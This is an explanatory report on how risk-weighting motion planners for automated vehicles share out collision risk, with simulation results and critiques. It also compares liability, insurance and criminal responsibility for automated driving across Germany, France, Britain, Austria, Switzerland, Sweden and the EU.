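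1. Ten times a second, it generates many candidate paths for the next two seconds, some further left or right, some faster or slower.
2. A neural network predicts where the other road users will probably be. From this the planner calculates, for each path, the probability of hitting each of them.
3. It estimates the harm that each person would suffer, using a model based on American crash data. The model gives the probability of a serious injury from the speeds, masses and angle of impact, and treats people without a vehicle around them as more fragile. It ignores age, sex and damage to property.
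4. It discards paths that are physically impossible, lead to a collision or exceed a maximum acceptable risk. If no path passes every test, it uses the best class that remains.
5. It calculates a cost for each remaining path, takes the cheapest and starts again. Normally the cost covers risk, travel time and comfort. If every path is too dangerous, only risk counts.

The masses in step 3 make a large difference. If a 1,600-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 34 km/h, the cyclist's speed changes by 32 km/h and the car's by only 2 km/h.

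The maximum in step 4 cannot be zero, because then the car would never move. Speed limits already imply a threshold like this, but nobody has had to state it as a number.

The heart of the planner is the risk cost in step 5. With simplified letters, the formula that Geisslinger and colleagues use is

risk cost = a × T + b × D + c × W − a × F

- T is total risk, divided by the number of road users.
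- D is inequality, the average difference in risk between any two road users.
- W protects the worst off. It is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on this path, however unlikely, raised to a power that brings it down to the scale of the other terms.
- F is responsibility. It multiplies each person's risk by a factor between 0 and just under 1, depending on how far that person is responsible for the danger, and adds up the results.

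The weights are a, b and c. Responsibility has the same weight as total risk so that the planner never favours endangering someone because they have broken a rule. But the formula as printed does not guarantee this, because T is an average and F is a sum. With two road users and a responsibility factor of 0.6, the formula would favour a higher risk to the responsible person. Dividing F by the number of road users would correct this.

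Geisslinger's (2024) dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, shows why no single term is enough. A planner designed only to equalise risk would injure two people severely for certain rather than expose one of them to a 10 per cent chance of a scratch. One designed only to minimise the worst possible harm would accept two certain, moderately severe injuries to avoid a 50 per cent chance of slightly worse ones.

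### Passing a cyclist with a car coming the other way

Suppose an automated car with one passenger follows a cyclist along a wide city street while another car approaches. It can pass the cyclist at a distance of 1.5 metres, the minimum under German traffic rules in towns, pass at 2 metres and come closer to the other car, or wait. Being hit during a pass would cause the cyclist harm of 0.6, and a slow bump from behind would cause harm of 0.3. A collision between the cars would cause harm of 0.3 to each occupant. All figures in the table except the distances are invented, and the probabilities, risks and costs are per million such situations.

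| | Pass at 1.5 m | Pass at 2 m | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions with the cyclist | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Collisions with the other car | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 6.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Risk to the passenger | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Risk to the other driver | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Total risk, averaged (T) | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Inequality (D) | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Worst harm, scaled down (W) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
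| Cost of lost time | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

Nobody has broken a rule, so responsibility drops out. The weights then decide which path is cheapest:

| What the planner minimises, besides lost time | Pass at 1.5 m | Pass at 2 m | Wait | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total risk only | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 | Pass at 1.5 m |
| Half total risk, half inequality | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 | Pass at 2 m |
| Half total risk, half worst harm | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 | Wait |
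| The passenger's risk only | 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | Pass at 1.5 m |

The penalty for lost time matters as much as the ethical weights. If the developers had set it at 2 instead of 2.5, the planner that minimises total risk would wait too. A maximum acceptable risk of one in a million for each person would also make the car wait, whatever the weights.

For a fleet that meets this situation 50 million times a year, always passing at 1.5 metres means 500 collisions with cyclists and 100 with oncoming cars. Always passing at 2 metres means 200 with cyclists and 500 with oncoming cars. Whoever sets the weights is choosing between these two groups of victims without knowing who they will be.

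### What the simulations found

Geisslinger ran an online survey to obtain weights. Participants answered nine questions, each offering two ways of dividing risk between two people. After he removed those who clicked through too fast, 247 remained, mostly young men and mostly from Germany. Their average weights were 53.5 per cent for total risk, 34.7 per cent for the worst off and 11.7 per cent for equality. With these weights, the car in the example would wait.

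Geisslinger then ran the planner through 2,000 simulated traffic situations and added up the harm from all collisions on the scale from 0 to 1. The baseline planner in the table leaves risk out of its cost function, and the selfish one minimises only the risk to its own vehicle.

| Planner | Own vehicle | Other vehicles | Pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected people | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
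| Baseline | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Considering risk at all brings the largest gain, since even the selfish planner nearly halves the total. The survey weights cut the harm to unprotected people by more than half compared with the selfish planner. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of risk from them to the automated vehicle, but people in other vehicles took on more of it. Harm to them rose by 1.07, compared with 0.51 for the automated vehicle.

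Minimising total risk alone did almost as well for unprotected people as the full mixture, and better for everyone else. This weakens the case for the mixture, at least in these simulations. The harm model already counts cyclists as fragile, so a planner that only minimises total risk will keep its distance from them. Adding a maximum acceptable risk helped more than fine-tuning the mixture. With a limit of 10 in a million, total harm under the survey weights fell from 15.21 to 12.00, compared with 14.90 for minimising total risk without a limit.

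All these numbers come from a test in which many of the situations were deliberately dangerous and the other road users followed fixed scripts, so they never braked for the automated car. Because of these scripts, Geisslinger also could not test the responsibility term. TUM (2023) announced that the group would try the software on the road with its research vehicle EDGAR.

### What critics object to

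Kirchmair and Paulo responded in the same journal with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo objected that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. Weights are meant to settle such conflicts, but the result is convincing only if someone has justified the weights.

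The case of the three pedestrians and the cyclist shows how serious this can be. If everyone the robotaxi hits suffers the greatest possible harm, and its one passenger is safe either way, braking in its lane gives an average risk of 0.6 across the five people. Swerving into the cyclist, who was in no danger, lowers the average to 0.2. Inequality also falls, from 0.6 to 0.4, and the worst harm stays the same. The formula therefore favours the swerve, which is hard to reconcile with the German constitutional court's decision on hijacked aircraft. The responsibility term might prevent the swerve if the pedestrians had crossed on red, but not if they had the right of way. A better safeguard would be to exclude paths like this one in advance, as the planner does with paths that exceed the maximum risk.

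The responsibility term is also a problem because the planner would give less weight to the safety of a child who breaks the traffic rules by running after a ball, while German traffic law demands extra care towards children. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that the software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

Tolksdorf and colleagues object on different grounds that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its planned path may be exact, but the other driver doesn't know it and may react badly. This point about what others can see holds, but they are mistaken that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision hurts each side. Its harm model uses both sides' masses and treats unprotected people separately.

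The researchers built a planner that also estimates how uncertain other drivers are about the car's next move, and tested it in 683 simulated situations. Compared with a planner that counted only the car's own risk, one that balanced the car's risk against other drivers' risk raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and reduced the others' by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. At a junction, for example, it let an approaching car pass before turning, while the planner that counted only the car's own risk turned first. A planner that counted only the others' risk did worst overall, because it put its own car in considerable danger. The researchers had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and here too the simulated traffic did not react.

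### The EU recommendations of 2020

The Munich group based its design largely on a 2020 report to the European Commission, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. Its 14 authors included Jean-François Bonnefon, who had earlier surveyed people on cars that sacrifice their passengers. The report makes 20 recommendations, several of which concern the distribution of risk:

- Recommendation 5 asks developers and regulators to redress inequalities in vulnerability. Pedestrians and cyclists should enjoy a level of protection similar to that of other road users, so a car may have to behave differently around them.
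- Recommendation 6 treats dilemmas as the extreme case of risk management. Developers should handle them through shared principles for distributing risk, not through a separate rule for each crash.
- Recommendation 8 calls for more user choice and for forms of consent that go beyond "take it or leave it".
- Recommendation 18 calls for a fair system of moral and legal blame, which should neither excuse avoidable harm nor create scapegoats.

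The recommendations are not binding, and they do not define "similar protection". If it means equal risk, the simulations suggest that providing it would increase total harm, since the planner that only equalised risk caused a third more harm than the one with the survey weights. If it means that cars should take account of how easily a cyclist is hurt, minimising total risk already does much of this.

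### Crossing a solid line to pass a cyclist

One of the 14 authors, Filippo Santoni de Sio, also helped develop the theory of meaningful human control. The idea came from the debate over automated weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be responsible for wrongful killings. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. The system's behaviour must respond to the reasons of the people concerned ("tracking"), and it must be traceable to someone who understands the system and can answer for it ("tracing"). Neither condition requires a person at the wheel, so a driverless car could meet both, while a car whose driver does not know what it will do next might not.

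Suryana and colleagues used the tracking condition to study an everyday case. They showed 18 experts (12 from universities and 6 from industry) a video in which an automated car takes a passenger to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but a double solid line forbids overtaking.

The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rules. The researchers used their answers to derive a framework that lets a car depart from a rule, within limits, when strict obedience would undermine other important values. Only one of the 18 experts specialised in law, which may have made flexibility look easier than it is.

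*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) models a similar case by scoring four paths for three people: a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, a driver in a hurry, and a cyclist who wants space but dislikes being followed. With equal weights, passing with the smallest gap scored best and staying behind the cyclist scored worst, but other weights changed which path scored best.

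The researchers multiply the score by a factor meant to keep anyone from being ignored. The factor shrinks as the weights become less equal and reaches zero if someone has no weight. But it is the same for all four paths, so as long as everyone has some weight, it cannot change which path is chosen. Developers can use it to spot lopsided weights, but it does not protect the cyclist from the result.

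German law largely answers this question without any weighing of risks. A Level 4 vehicle must obey the traffic rules, and since it can lawfully continue behind the cyclist, it has no reason to stop and ask the technical supervisor for an exception. It must follow the cyclist until the line ends. If that seems absurd on an empty road, the legislature can change the rule or the authorities can change the markings for every driver, but manufacturers should not decide for themselves which rules their cars may break.

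### Could a choice of weights be a design defect?

The weights are part of the design, so the usual test for a defect applies. An injured cyclist could argue that different weights would have left him more room and that changing them costs almost nothing in production. The manufacturer could reply that this would have shifted risk to someone else. In the example above, passing at 2 metres cuts the cyclist's risk from 6.0 to 2.4 but raises each car occupant's from 0.6 to 3.0. A court should not call a reasonable compromise defective just because another one was possible.

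The cyclist's case is stronger in three situations:

- The weights favour the passengers. EU type-approval rules forbid this at Level 4, and under the new Product Liability Act the breach of such a safety rule can lead the court to presume a defect.
- The car saved time at the expense of safety. If waiting ten seconds would have lowered everybody's risk, the manufacturer cannot claim that it was protecting someone else.
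- The manufacturer kept the weights after its own data showed that the fleet was hitting far more cyclists than expected.

The cyclist would also have to show that other weights would have prevented the injury. With a planner like the one from Munich, an expert could replay the situation with different weights. If a neural network chooses the path directly, there may be no separate weights to change, so the expert can only compare how the car behaves in similar situations.

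### Who should set the weights?

At present the manufacturer decides how a vehicle shares out risk, within the traffic and approval rules, and need not publish its choices. It has a commercial reason to favour passengers and short journey times, because its customers notice both.

Leaving the choice to users would be worse. A passenger may choose a gentler ride, but a setting that makes the passenger safer at the cyclist's expense lets the passenger decide how much risk someone else bears. Recommendation 8 makes sense for comfort and data, but hardly for sharing out risk.

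Surveys can inform the decision about how to share out risk, but they are not a sufficient basis for it. Geisslinger acknowledges that the average of 247 differing opinions is a compromise, not a consensus, and suggests asking people in future which settings they could accept. Even a representative survey would not settle how much extra risk a minority may have to bear.

The legislature should therefore decide the limits. It could cap the risk to any one person and require that automated cars put no group, such as cyclists, in more danger than human drivers do. Manufacturers could choose their weights within these limits.

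Geisslinger discusses two ways to check compliance. Manufacturers could disclose how their software makes such decisions, but this exposes trade secrets and works only if people can interpret the software. Or an authority could test the cars in selected situations without looking at the code. It could use the 2,000 simulations to find suitable situations. In most of them the ethical principles led to similar paths, but in some the planned positions two seconds ahead were more than ten metres apart. By testing cars in situations like these, the KBA could see how a manufacturer's weights affect driving in practice. It could then compare the results with the fleet's actual collisions, counted separately for pedestrians, cyclists and car occupants.

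## How do other European countries divide responsibility?

A company that runs the same robotaxi in Munich, Lyon and Vienna faces one set of EU rules on how the vehicle is built, but a different law in each city on who pays when it hits someone. The EU has harmonised three areas of law that matter after an accident:

- Product liability: under Directive 2024/2853, injured people have essentially the same claim against the manufacturer in every member state.
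- Compulsory insurance: under the Motor Insurance Directive, member states must require liability cover, normally at least €6.45 million per accident for injuries and €1.3 million for property damage. Victims can claim directly from the insurer.
- Vehicle approval: a type that one member state has approved under EU rules can be sold in all of them.

National law still governs the liability of keepers and drivers. The insurance directive only obliges insurers to cover the liability that national law creates, and the European Court of Justice has left states free to define it, as long as they do not automatically or disproportionately deprive victims of compensation. In Ireland, for example, an injured pedestrian generally has to prove that somebody drove carelessly. That is hard to prove if the car was driving itself and its driver was allowed to look away, so even a generous insurance policy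 is of little use to the pedestrian. By the end of 2030, the Commission must review how well the directive works for automated vehicles.

### Approval for 1,500 vehicles a year

Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to get EU approval for Level 4 systems for three uses: carrying people or goods within a defined area, driving a fixed route between two hubs, and parking in a prepared car park. The small-series scheme exempts manufacturers from some of the usual requirements but limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year across the EU. An operator that wanted 10,000 robotaxis of one type would need almost seven years to register them.

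The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages quote the Commission's 2022 explanation for the small-series limit. The Commission said that companies had tested only a few prototypes, that the industry expected low volumes for two to three years, and that experience with small series would help it write rules for larger ones by July 2024. It missed that date. The European Commission (2025) said in a written answer of May 2025 that it planned to lift the limit for valet parking that year and for the other uses by 2026.

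In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) took the first step by preparing the way for automated valet parking in an unlimited number of vehicles. The Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) then adapted the general approval rules. Neither regulation removes the limit on the number of robotaxis, shuttles or driverless lorries. The new UN regulation could help the EU remove it, since the proposal in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) covered cars, buses and lorries.

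Under the parking rules, the car may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle that is in its path, crosses it or cuts in. The manufacturer remains solely responsible for meeting these requirements, even if another company runs the car park's equipment. This responsibility concerns approval, but a breach could also help an injured pedestrian establish a defect.

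Each state decides where automated vehicles may operate and what their users may do, so EU approval does not give a vehicle the right to drive itself on every European road.

### France: an involved vehicle is enough

France's traffic accident law of 5 July 1985, known as the loi Badinter, gives victims a claim whenever a motor vehicle is "involved" in the accident. The driver or keeper is liable without fault, and the insurer pays. Neither force majeure nor the act of a third party is a defence. If a hacker steered a shuttle into a cyclist, the cyclist would have a claim in France but might not have one in Germany.

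French law is also more generous to victims who made a mistake. Injured pedestrians, cyclists and passengers normally lose their claim only if their own inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident. Children under 16, people over 70 and severely disabled people lose it only if they deliberately sought the harm. An adult pedestrian who carelessly steps into the road usually receives full compensation for injuries, whereas a German court would reduce the amount. French law has no liability cap like the one in section 12 StVG.

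Drivers are less well protected. Their own fault can reduce or exclude their claim, and a driver hurt in a crash involving no other vehicle cannot claim from the car's liability insurer. As in Germany, the driver must rely on separate insurance or a claim against the manufacturer.

A French ordinance of 14 April 2021, applicable since September 2022, changed criminal responsibility but not the 1985 law. A driver who uses the system as intended cannot be punished for the way it drives. That protection ends if the driver takes control, fails to do so within the period allowed after a request, ignores police instructions or does not give way to an emergency vehicle. The French rule mentions emergency vehicles expressly, whereas a German driver who hears a siren has to work out from the system description whether to take over.

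While the system is driving, the manufacturer can be prosecuted for negligent homicide or injury if it was at fault. In France the company itself can be prosecuted, whereas companies cannot be convicted of crimes in Germany. But under the general French rule on corporate crime, one of the company's organs or representatives must have committed the offence, so a failure spread across several teams may be hard to punish there too.

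### Great Britain: the insurer pays first

British law does not generally hold a vehicle's keeper liable without fault. A pedestrian hit by an ordinary car must prove that the driver was negligent, which would be impossible if a system were driving and the person in the driver's seat had lawfully looked away. Parliament dealt with this problem in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018.

Under section 2, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is directly liable for the damage. It must pay the person in the driver's seat as well as passengers and strangers, which closes the gap that Level 3 drivers face in Germany and France. The insurer does not have to pay for damage to the automated vehicle itself, and it can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. The policy can also exclude an insured person's own claim if that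 person tampered with the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. Under section 5, the insurer can recover its payment from anyone else who is liable to the victim, including the manufacturer.

The word "causes" in the British rule could become a problem. If a child runs in front of a driverless shuttle and is hit even though the shuttle brakes perfectly, a British insurer could argue that the child, not the shuttle, caused the accident. Under German law, the keeper is liable because the accident arose from the vehicle's operation.

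The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds rules on who is responsible for the driving. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and the government's safety principles must aim for such vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle behaves. The "user-in-charge", who must be able to take over, cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself, but loses this immunity once the time to respond to a takeover request runs out. The user also remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Vehicles that don't need a user-in-charge must have a licensed operator.

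Regulators can fine the authorised entity or restrict its authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information is a crime, with heavier penalties if it leads to a death or serious injury. These rules resemble the regulatory offences that might fill the gap in German criminal law.

The insurance provisions of the 2018 Act have been in force since April 2021, but they apply only to vehicles the government has recognised as self-driving, and it had recognised none when Parliament passed the 2024 Act. In June 2025 the government planned to allow commercial passenger pilots from spring 2026 and to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the rules on the user's immunity and the authorised entity do not yet apply. A person who uses a German Level 3 system on a British motorway is still an ordinary driver and has to watch the road.

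### Austria, Switzerland and Sweden

Austria, like Germany, makes the keeper liable without fault, but it allows a wider defence. The keeper can avoid liability by proving that the accident was unavoidable and did not result from a defect in the vehicle or a failure of its equipment. This defence would not cover an accident caused by a software error. If a child runs in front of a shuttle that has no defect and is working properly, the German keeper is liable, but the Austrian keeper may owe nothing unless the situation had created an exceptional operational danger.

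Austria began with tests and narrowly defined functions. *Automatisiertes Fahren* (Eisenberger, Gruber and colleagues, 2016) reproduces the draft that led to Austria's rules. Under the draft, a driver could hand over certain tasks if an ordinance permitted it for that kind of road, speed and vehicle, but always remained responsible for taking over again. The article also criticises the 2016 amendment to the Vienna Convention for leaving questions of social policy to technical bodies. The EU has since done something similar, because its approval rules determine how safely a vehicle must drive, while the states decide who pays if it does not. Austria can fine a company for criminal offences by its managers, and for those by its staff if poor organisation made them possible.

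Switzerland's rules on automated driving took effect on 1 March 2025. They allow three uses:

- On motorways, drivers may let an approved system drive and stop watching, but must be ready to take over.
- Driverless vehicles may run on routes that the cantons have approved, with an operator monitoring them from a control centre.
- Cars may park themselves in designated car parks.

In Switzerland, a vehicle's keeper is strictly liable, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. The keeper avoids liability only in cases of force majeure or gross fault by the victim or a third party, and only if neither the keeper's own fault nor a defect in the vehicle contributed to the accident. Claims against the manufacturer fall under a Swiss act modelled on the EU's 1985 product liability directive, because Switzerland does not have to adopt the new one.

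In Sweden, people injured in traffic can claim compensation without proving that anyone is liable. Under the Traffic Damage Act of 1975, drivers and passengers claim from the insurer of the vehicle they were in, and pedestrians claim from the insurer of the vehicle that hit them. The insurer can reduce the payment for serious misconduct, such as gross negligence, but not for a moment's inattention. Someone who breaks a leg while driving a Level 3 company car is therefore covered without proving a defect. In criminal cases, prosecutors must still prove an offence, and courts can fine companies as well as individuals.

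The Swedish system has the simplest way of compensating victims. Like the German system, it gives manufacturers a reason to improve their software only to the extent that recourse claims against them succeed.

### One crash under three laws

A Level 3 car is driving itself along a motorway while the person at the wheel lawfully reads email. It enters a closed lane without requesting a takeover, severely injures a road worker and hits a barrier. The driver breaks an arm. The British column shows the position if the 2024 Act were fully in force and the car had been authorised.

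| | Germany | France | Great Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays the worker? | The keeper's insurer, up to €10 million under keeper liability | The car's insurer, with no statutory cap | The car's insurer, which is itself liable |
| Who pays the driver? | The manufacturer, if the driver can establish a defect, or separate driver cover | The same | The car's insurer |
| Who can be punished? | Individuals at the manufacturer who were negligent | Negligent individuals, and the manufacturer as a company if it was at fault | Negligent individuals or companies under ordinary criminal law; regulators can also penalise the authorised entity |
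| Who may sue the manufacturer? | The worker, the driver and the insurer | The same | The same, but under product liability rules based on the 1985 directive |

Under current British law, the driver would be worse off because they should have watched the road. The worker could prove negligence fairly easily, the police could prosecute the driver, and the insurer would owe the driver nothing for the broken arm.

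### When a German car crashes abroad

If a car from Stuttgart hits a French worker near Strasbourg, a German court hearing the claim would apply the EU's Rome II Regulation. Its basic rule is that the law of the country where the injury occurs governs the claim, so French law applies and the German liability caps do not. EU insurance law requires the German policy to provide at least the cover that is compulsory in France.

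An exception applies when the victim and the person liable live in the same country. If the Stuttgart car injures a passenger from Heidelberg, German law applies even though the crash happened in France. The court must still take account of local traffic rules. A driver who is allowed to read email on a German motorway cannot rely on section 1b StVG after crossing the border and may have to watch the road.

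French, Austrian and Swiss courts apply the Hague Convention of 1971 to these cases instead of Rome II. Under the convention, which Germany has not joined, the law of the country where the car is registered sometimes applies. If the car from Stuttgart hits a tree near Strasbourg and injures a passenger who lives in Poland, a German court would normally apply French law, while a French court would apply German law. The passenger's lawyer would have to compare the two laws before choosing where to sue.

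Different rules apply to claims against the manufacturer, which under Rome II usually fall under the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the model was also sold there. One accident can thus involve French law for the claim against the insurer and Polish law for the claim against the manufacturer. This matters less within the EU now that product liability is largely uniform, but older rules can still apply if the victim lives in Britain or Switzerland.

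### One liability rule for Europe?

A 2016 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee examined the parallel conflict-of-laws rules and how driverless cars might affect them. In 2018, the Parliament's research service assessed a common EU approach to liability and insurance. It identified four risks that existing rules might not handle well: software failures, network failures, hacking and programmers' choices. It considered options ranging from reforming the product liability and motor insurance directives to creating an EU insurance scheme that would pay regardless of fault.

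The assessment put the benefit of introducing automated vehicles five years earlier at about €148 billion. A common liability rule would produce that benefit only if differences between national liability rules had delayed manufacturers by five years. The German experience gives little support for this. Mercedes-Benz and BMW stopped offering Level 3 because of cost and demand, although Germany's liability rules were clear.

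A better argument for a common rule is that manufacturers use largely the same software in every country. In the earlier example, an €8 million update would prevent €12 million in accident costs. If those costs are split equally between two countries, and insurers recover 90 per cent of their payments from the manufacturer in one but only 30 per cent in the other, the update saves the manufacturer only €7.2 million, so it has no financial reason to develop it. Weak recourse in one country can therefore make cars less safe in both. A common rule would also spare victims and insurers some of the disputes over which law applies.

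The case for leaving liability to the member states is that liability rules are only one part of how a country compensates injured people. Swedish traffic insurance works alongside a broad welfare state, German health insurers recover treatment costs from motor insurers, and courts in different countries award very different sums for pain and suffering. A common rule on who is liable would leave these differences in place, and a compromise could give French or Swedish victims less than they get now. The Commission also withdrew its much more limited AI liability proposal because it expected no agreement.

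The EU could avoid most of this with a minimum rule requiring motor insurers to compensate anyone injured by a vehicle that was driving itself, including the person at the wheel, without proof of fault or a defect. Countries could offer more. Sweden would have to change little, Ireland would close its gap, and Germany would have to protect its Level 3 drivers better. The rule would not settle recourse, which needs separate rules.

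### What the Commission is working on

The Commission's current plans focus on approval and testing. Its March 2025 action plan for the car industry led to a declaration on cross-border testbeds, which Germany, France and Luxembourg drafted. electrive's *17 EU member states eye 'cross-border' autonomous driving tests* (2026) describes the declaration as non-binding. The European Commission's *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026) lists 18 countries that signed on 8 June, one more than electrive counted. Spain, Portugal, Slovakia and Norway had joined by the end of September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up autonomous vehicle trials with new multi-country partnership* (2026).

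The signatories want to agree on common principles for permits and approvals and run joint projects in public transport, freight and logistics. The EU has set aside €20 million for the digital infrastructure. According to a note by the Council of the European Union (2026), the preparatory talks showed that states need to harmonise more closely how they permit, approve and operate these vehicles. The carmakers' association VDA (2026) wants a single European framework for the same matters and more mutual recognition of approvals, but does not list liability among its demands.

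Meanwhile, countries are still making their own laws. Luxembourg helped draft the declaration and announced its own legal framework less than three weeks after signing it, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg to Introduce Legal Framework For Automated Vehicles* (2026). Seven other states, including Austria, the Netherlands and Spain, have asked the Commission for harmonised rules, according to 24 Orë's *Shtatë vende të BE-së kërkojnë rregulla të përbashkëta për automjetet autonome* (2026).

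In June 2026 the European Commission launched an initiative called Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities to move Level 4 passenger services beyond isolated trials. Its first call drew 39 expressions of interest from partnerships led by cities, according to the Commission's *European cities set out ambitions for autonomous mobility under ADACities*, published on 4 December. Most of the partnerships hope to add to existing public transport. The partnerships face differing national approval procedures and do not know how to pay for the services after the test phase. Cities and companies can apply for EU research funding for further work until 16 February 2027.
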